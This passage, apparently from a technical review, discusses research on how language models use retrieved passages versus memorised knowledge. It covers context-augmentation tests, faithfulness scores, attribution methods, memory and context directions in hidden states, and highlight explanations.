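Another approach is to add text to the passage in the hope that the model will use it better. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (Yu, Heyman and colleagues, October 2026) compared five kinds of added text on seven models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. After one sentence of the passage, the researchers inserted blank space, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase of it, an explanation by the model itself, or an explanation by a stronger "teacher" model. They repeated this for every sentence and averaged the results. The models that wrote the explanations did not see the question.

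The teacher's explanations raised accuracy most, taking Gemma-4b, a small Google model, from 45.7 to 55.0 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical questions. But an insertion can correct some answers and make others wrong, so Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether it moved the model towards the right answer or only disrupted the model's answering.

Their *sign-randomisation test* uses the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the best wrong option. The model answers correctly when the margin is positive. If the margin is −0.4 and an inserted explanation raises it by 0.6, the new margin is 0.2 and the answer is corrected. The test keeps the size of that change but picks its direction at random, so the margin becomes either 0.2 or −1.0. The researchers did this for every insertion and counted the corrected and broken answers, then repeated the process 1,000 times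 to estimate the effect of changes with no consistent direction. A method passes if the number of answers it corrects is above the 95 per cent range of the random results and the number it breaks is not above the corresponding range.

For Gemma-4b, the teacher's explanations corrected the answer at 14.1 per cent of positions, well above the random range of 7.8 to 8.7 per cent. But they also made a correct answer wrong at 4.7 per cent of positions, above the random range of 3.2 to 3.8 per cent, so the method failed.

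Random changes of the same size, with no consistent direction, corrected 8.2 per cent of answers on average and broke 3.5 per cent. They would therefore have raised accuracy by 4.7 points, half of the actual gain, which is why such a test is useful. Gemma-4b originally got most of the questions wrong, so there were probably more answers to correct than to break. Random changes don't explain the other half of the gain, and the method corrected three answers for each one it broke. It improved accuracy but failed the test because it also broke more answers than the random changes did.

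A method can also pass without improving accuracy. Blank space passed for Gemma-4b on DRUID, although accuracy was 87.1 per cent both with and without it. Over the 21 combinations of model and dataset, the teacher's explanations passed 8 times, the model's own explanations 6, copies and blank space 4 each, and paraphrases 2. These results suggest that adding information works better than only adding length, but even the teacher's explanations passed in fewer than half of the combinations.

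An insertion that could change an answer at all did so at only about half of the positions in the passage. None of ten sentence features, such as length or overlap with the question, predicted which positions would work, just as no single property of DRUID's passages had predicted their use.

### Following the context and being correct

A model scores higher on both ACU and the CUB score when it follows a relevant passage, even if the passage is false. Both measure faithfulness to the context, which can increase while factual accuracy falls. Switching GPT-4.1 from the default prompt to the best one raised the rate at which it followed CounterFact's false sentences from 25.7 to 95.6 per cent and lowered its rate of correct answers from 72.7 to 4.4 per cent.

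The conflicting passages in Natural Questions are also false, because a language model replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B scored better than GPT-4.1 because it followed these passages more often, in 66 per cent of cases compared with 54. But GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer more often, in 25 per cent of cases compared with 17.

A model can also lose points for a true answer when the evidence is real. Given the passage about eliminating cervical cancer, Qwen2.5-7B still answered, correctly, that the claim about the HPV vaccine was false. It scored zero because the passage was insufficient. The score for irrelevant passages has a similar flaw. At least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading each of 244 supposedly irrelevant passages from Natural Questions, 14 per cent of the total. Some of those passages probably did contain the answer, and the models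 lost points for using it.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often retrieved documents are wrong. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts read the Google results for 458 queries. The experts attributed disagreement among the results to misinformation for only 5 queries, and to outdated pages for 62. The researchers picked queries likely to produce disagreement, so these counts don't show how often either problem occurs in ordinary searches. But the counts do suggest that outdated pages, like the old council page naming Holm, are a more common problem than misinformation. A score for following a single passage doesn't distinguish a model that follows the June report from one that follows the old page.

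Being able to check a document before using it would help models, but it may not be enough. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave 12 models suggested answers, some of them wrong, in eight fields from arithmetic to genetics. On logic problems, models that had correctly judged a suggested answer to be wrong still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. This may be an argument for the Multi-agent procedure, which removes passages the model judges irrelevant from the input before the model answers.

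Kawada and Kellis also measured how much weight a model's first opinion keeps once outside evidence arrives. They describe the final odds between a suggested answer and an alternative as:

log(final odds) = w × log(initial odds) + the pull of the evidence

In Bayesian reasoning, w is 1. In arithmetic problems, it was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models tested. Suppose a model favours the correct answer to a sum by 9 to 1, and a faulty calculator reports a different one. With w at 0.5, the model's preference shrinks to 3 to 1 before the effect of the calculator's answer is added. The same evidence could therefore help a weak model but harm a strong one, which had more correct answers to lose, and the experiments confirmed this.

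## Tracing an output to memory or to context

Comparing a model's output with and without a passage often doesn't show whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passage. If the model has memorized the name Lund and the newspaper report in its input also names Lund, either could have supplied the answer.

Augenstein's group has tried to determine whether an answer comes from memory or from context by looking inside the model. One study traced memory to training examples and neurons, another separated memory from context in the model's internal activity, and a third tested methods that mark the words that led to an answer. Each found some evidence of where answers come from, but none of the methods reliably identifies the source of an individual answer.

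### Training examples and neurons

An *attribution method* scores training examples, neurons or input words by how much they contributed to an output. In *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared two families of these methods that researchers had studied separately.

*Instance attribution* looks for the training examples behind a prediction. If a model answers Holm, the method should ideally turn up the old council pages that named Holm. Both versions in the study rely on gradients. An example's gradient, g, records how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on that example. *Gradient similarity* is the dot product of two gradients:

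gradient similarity = g(test example) · g(training example)

The score is high when learning from the training example would also reduce the error on the test example. An *influence function* adds a correction:

influence = g(test example) · H⁻¹ g(training example)

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. Apart from its sign, the result estimates how the error on the test example would change if the training example had counted slightly more during training.

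*Neuron attribution* estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. The study used *integrated gradients*, which raises a neuron's activity in small steps from zero to its actual value and measures at each step how strongly the change affects the prediction's probability. The neuron's score is the average effect multiplied by its actual activity. Yu and her co-authors applied this to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which earlier researchers had described as a model's main store of facts.

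One family returns examples and the other returns neurons, so the researchers built a bridge in each direction. *NA-Instances* uses neurons to find training examples. It scores a training example by the important neurons it shares with the test example:

score = the sum of (2^s − 1) ÷ log₂(rank + 1) over the shared neurons

Here s is the neuron's attribution score for the training example, and rank is its place in that example's list. A shared neuron with a score of 1 adds 1 if it ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks third. *IA-Neurons* works in the reverse direction, taking the most influential training examples and collecting the top neuron of each.

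An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model actually used. To test *sufficiency*, the researchers switched off every MLP neuron except the highest-scoring one and counted how many predictions stayed the same. To test *comprehensiveness*, they switched off only the 100 highest-scoring neurons, which should change many predictions if those neurons matter.

They ran the tests on three small models they had fine-tuned to classify text. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence.

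| | OPT-125m | Pythia-410m | BLOOM-560m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top neuron left on | 88.0 | 77.6 | 70.6 |
| Only a random neuron left on | 87.0 | 77.8 | 69.8 |
| Top 100 neurons off | 67.8 | 99.8 | 68.8 |
| 100 random neurons off | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The top neuron scored within about a point of a random one, so the sufficiency test provides almost no information about the neuron it was meant to assess. Switching off the top 100 neurons had a clear effect in OPT and BLOOM but none in Pythia. The effect shrank to about 5 points on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and disappeared on CommonsenseQA, which uses multiple-choice questions.

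Switching off 100 of OPT's neurons changed 32 per cent of its predictions, but switching off all but one changed only 12 or 13 per cent. Perhaps the other neurons normally counterbalance those 100 and change the prediction when left active without them. If so, a neuron can affect a prediction without storing the knowledge behind it.

Yu and colleagues were most surprised by how often the models' predictions stayed the same without their MLP neurons. They infer that much of the knowledge lies in the attention layers. Some predictions will have stayed the same by chance, because AVeriTeC has only four labels. A damaged model that labelled every claim "refuted" would still match its earlier predictions wherever it had already answered "refuted". But chance can't explain all the matches, because MNLI's three labels are about equally common. A constant answer there would preserve roughly a third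 of the predictions, and OPT kept 89 per cent.

The inference about attention still rests on elimination, since the researchers did not test attention components. On AVeriTeC and MNLI, the input also contains both texts the model has to compare, and comparing them may require little stored knowledge. CommonsenseQA offers better support, because the model sees only a question and possible answers. OPT kept 82 per cent of its predictions there with a single neuron.

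The training examples were no more informative. For BLOOM on MNLI, the influence function's top ten examples for every test item came from the same 30 of 10,000 training examples, so they can hardly explain individual predictions. NA-Instances drew on 1,776 examples in the same test, but it was the less varied method on CommonsenseQA for two of the three models.

To test whether the "influential" examples held the knowledge the models used, the researchers fine-tuned models on those examples alone. On AVeriTeC, the same number of randomly chosen examples gave better results. On MNLI, the best set consisted of the examples that NA-Instances had ranked *least* influential. In her keynote, Augenstein described influential and random examples as on par, which understates the advantage of random examples on AVeriTeC. Random examples probably do well because they are more varied and so cover more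 of the task. This makes the test somewhat unfair, because the examples that a method correctly identifies as behind one prediction may well resemble each other.

A more basic limit for tracing facts is that the study's methods searched only the fine-tuning examples, at most 10,000 per task, so they could not trace what the models had learned in their original training. Augenstein concluded in the keynote that attribution can in theory identify the knowledge behind a prediction, but that it requires a lot of computation and full access to the weights, and can give contradictory results when researchers apply it to only some of the weights.

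### Memory and context as two directions

A model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. Researchers often find that some property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Minder and colleagues found a single direction that could be used to steer a model towards its memory or towards the context when the two conflicted.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that one direction is not enough, because memory and context don't always compete. They distinguish five types of interaction. In a *conflicting* case, the two sources give different answers and the model outputs one of them, as with Holm and Lund. In a *supportive* case, both sources give the same answer. In a *complementary* case, each source supplies part of the answer.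 For example, the report might name the new mayor's party, while memory supplies the name of its leader. When the context is *irrelevant*, the model relies on memory. In *knowledge suppression*, both sources give the same answer but the model outputs a different one.

The argument against a single direction is short. Let c be the contribution of context and p that of memory. A single direction gives one reading:

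reading = a × c + b × p

Many pairs of c and p produce the same reading. If a is 1 and b is −1, for example, a reading of zero could mean that neither source contributed or that both contributed strongly and equally. One would expect the second possibility in a supportive case.

This proves that separating two contributions takes at least two numbers, but not that two are enough or that any particular pair of directions represents memory and context. As evidence that two are enough, the researchers report that two directions capture practically all the variation in the hidden states of the answer words. But their formula weights each direction by the fourth power of its strength, so a direction a tenth as strong as another counts for a ten-thousandth as much, and weaker directions could matter without showing up in the result.

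To find the two directions, they gave a model the same question and passage with three different instructions: ignore the context, use only the context, or consider the context. They then copied internal activity from one run into another and checked how the answer changed, a method called *activation patching*. This first showed which layers mattered, roughly layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

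Next, in the run with the "consider" instruction, they replaced only the part of the hidden state along a candidate memory direction with the matching part from the "ignore" run. They adjusted the direction until this swap made the model give its memory answer. They learned a context direction in the same way from the "use only the context" run, and kept the two directions at right angles. They learned both directions on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then applied them to other datasets.

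With the directions fixed, they could measure p and c at each word as a model wrote an explanation of its answer:

memory share = |p| ÷ (|p| + |c|)

If p is 3 and c is 2, the memory share is 0.6 and the context share 0.4. The formula drops the signs, so a hidden state that points away from the memory direction counts as much as one that points towards it.

The shares should not be read as literal proportions. In a check with no passage, p averaged 0.82 and c 0.24, so the formula still assigned 23 per cent of the output to context. The measure does respond to context, since that share rose to 47 per cent with the first 50 tokens of the passage and to 51 per cent with all of it.

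In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answers leaned towards the context direction when the two sources conflicted and towards the memory direction when they agreed. Llama's explanations usually began closer to the context and then drew on both sources, slightly more on memory. When the researchers prompted Llama to reason step by step, its alignment with memory fell on three of the four datasets, while its alignment with context stayed about the same.

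Islam and colleagues also studied hallucination, meaning text that the supplied context does not support, using Llama-3.1-8B responses in which human annotators had marked such text. In their abstract, they describe a strong alignment between hallucinated text and the memory direction, but on RAGTruth, the larger of the two datasets, the average memory share was 0.54 for hallucinated examples and 0.51 for the others. That 0.03 gap is about a tenth of the shift between giving the model no passage and giving it a full one. It implies a large overlap between the two groups, so the memory share would be a poor way to detect hallucination in individual answers.

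The evidence from intervention is better. When the researchers set p and c themselves, a model's answer matched the one it gave under an explicit instruction in 83 to 96 per cent of cases. They then set p and c to values typical of non-hallucinated text for 450 RAGTruth examples and had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judge the new responses.

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucinated responses out of 450 |
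|---|---|
| None | 243 |
| Memory component lowered | 202 |
| Context component raised | 221 |
| Both | 193 |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from lowering the memory component. The drop from 243 to 221 could easily be chance. If raising the context component had no effect, a comparison of two separate groups would still show a difference at least that large about one time in seven. ReDeEP, an earlier method from another group, improved a net 73 responses, compared with 50 here, although it made 99 worse. Islam and colleagues accept that their memory direction is not the only cause of hallucination and does not fully explain it.

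Other researchers found a similar internal signal in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), which examined names in generated text. They first checked whether a model could recall each name without the context, then compared its internal activity when the name came from memory and when it came from context. In all three models, the two overlapped in the early layers and separated from the middle layers onwards, roughly where Islam and colleagues found their directions.

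But a signal that tracks memory may also track other things. Islam and colleagues cite the right angle between their directions as evidence that they are well separated, yet their training procedure forces that angle. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that steering one internal feature often affected many concepts, even when the features occupied separate spaces. Lowering the memory component may therefore have reduced hallucination partly by changing something else, such as how cautious or brief the responses were. Counting how many correct details the steered responses lost would help test this possibility.

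### Highlighting the words behind an answer

A *highlight explanation* marks the words in the input that led to the output. It is easier for someone reading a chatbot's answer to use than directions in a hidden state, which mean little to that reader. If the model took its answer from the newspaper report, the explanation should mark "Lund" in the report.

Researchers usually test highlights by deleting the marked words and checking whether the answer changes, but deletion produces odd text and there is no correct explanation to compare with. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, instead built cases in which the answer shows whether the model used its memory or the passage. They asked each model a question without context, then supplied a passage with a different answer. One question asks where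 Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters. The model answers Newport from memory and the passage says Ankara, so a model that answers Ankara must have used the passage.

The study had four set-ups: one passage that conflicts with the model's memory, one irrelevant passage, two passages that conflict with memory and with each other, and one irrelevant passage with one conflicting passage. The labels for where an answer came from are less certain when the model gives the answer it has in memory, because the passage may contain that answer too. For example, the passage about Newport County also mentions that the club is based in Newport, Wales, so the answer "Newport" could come from either source.

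The researchers compared four methods on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

- *Feature ablation* replaces one input token at a time with a blank and measures how far the score of the answer falls.
- *Integrated gradients* works as it does for neurons, but applies to input words.
- *Attention* shows which words receive most weight from one influential attention head in the last layer.
- *MechLight*, the group's own method, searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer, then shows which words that head gives most weight.

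Sun and colleagues first measured how much the scores of the five top-ranked words reduce uncertainty about whether an answer came from context or memory. With one conflicting passage, feature ablation typically removed about 20 per cent of the uncertainty and MechLight about 17 per cent, while integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9 per cent. When the task was to identify which of two passages the model had used, MechLight removed 25 per cent and feature ablation 18 per cent. They rate MechLight the best method overall, although it removed at most a quarter of the uncertainty.

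MechLight also needs both rival answers in advance, an advantage it would lack in practice. Someone who knows that memory gives Newport and the passage gives Ankara can already identify the source by looking at the model's answer.

The methods did better at locating the answer within the passage. The researchers scored this by the reciprocal of the answer's rank among the highlighted words, so first place scores 1 and third place 0.33. With one conflicting passage, the median was 0.35 for MechLight, 0.31 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for feature ablation. Integrated gradients was the second-best method at this task, although Sun and colleagues conclude that it has little value for explaining context use. It can often find the answer in a passage without showing whether the model took it from there.

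All four methods did worse on long passages. On ConflictQA, for example, they often failed to rank the answer among the top ten words. When the input held two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one. These biases persisted when the researchers swapped the passages. If a method highlighted the June report more strongly than the old council page, that might therefore reflect only the order of the documents.

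The researchers read 50 failures from each of the four datasets. In each failure, the model had copied the answer from the passage, but none of the top five words matched it. Some of the highlights were punctuation or words such as "the", and others were names and descriptions close to the answer. In about half of the failures on two of the datasets, the highlighted words were in the question.

Standard faithfulness tests would not have exposed these problems. When Qwen2.5-7B was given one conflicting passage, deleting the words marked by attention lowered the model's confidence more than deleting those marked by any other method, in both datasets the researchers checked. Yet attention was among the worst methods at revealing the answer's source. Words can affect an answer, as the words of the question do, without showing where the answer came from.

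Later work by the group casts further doubt on relying on any one test. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Augenstein and Atanasova, describes an experiment called FaithMATE on *chain-of-thought* explanations, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Some measures of their faithfulness alter the input or the written reasoning, while others make the model unlearn the knowledge stated in a reasoning step. Both kinds test whether the answer changes as it should. The researchers trained three models to score well on one measure at a time, then tested them on the other five. Gains on one text-altering measure usually did not carry over to another. Training on the unlearning measure brought more consistent gains.

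An output is still hardest to trace when memory and context agree. Sun and colleagues left this case out because the answer is then the same whichever source the model used. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) studies it and finds that existing attribution methods fail when the context overlaps with what the model has already learned. When the researchers used the methods to label the source, all of them performed near chance. The model that has Lund both in its memory and in the report is an example of this case, which should be common in practice, since many retrieved documents repeat things a model has already learned.

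In the thesis, Sun proposes that explanations should state whether parametric knowledge contributed to an answer, and cites the directions found by Islam and colleagues as a first step. For now, users may do better to check the documents themselves. In a fact-checking study from the thesis, participants saw a model's verdict on a claim, in some conditions with a written explanation, and could open two passages of evidence. Sixty-four per cent opened both passages for every claim, and they often used the evidence to catch explanations that were persuasive but misleading.
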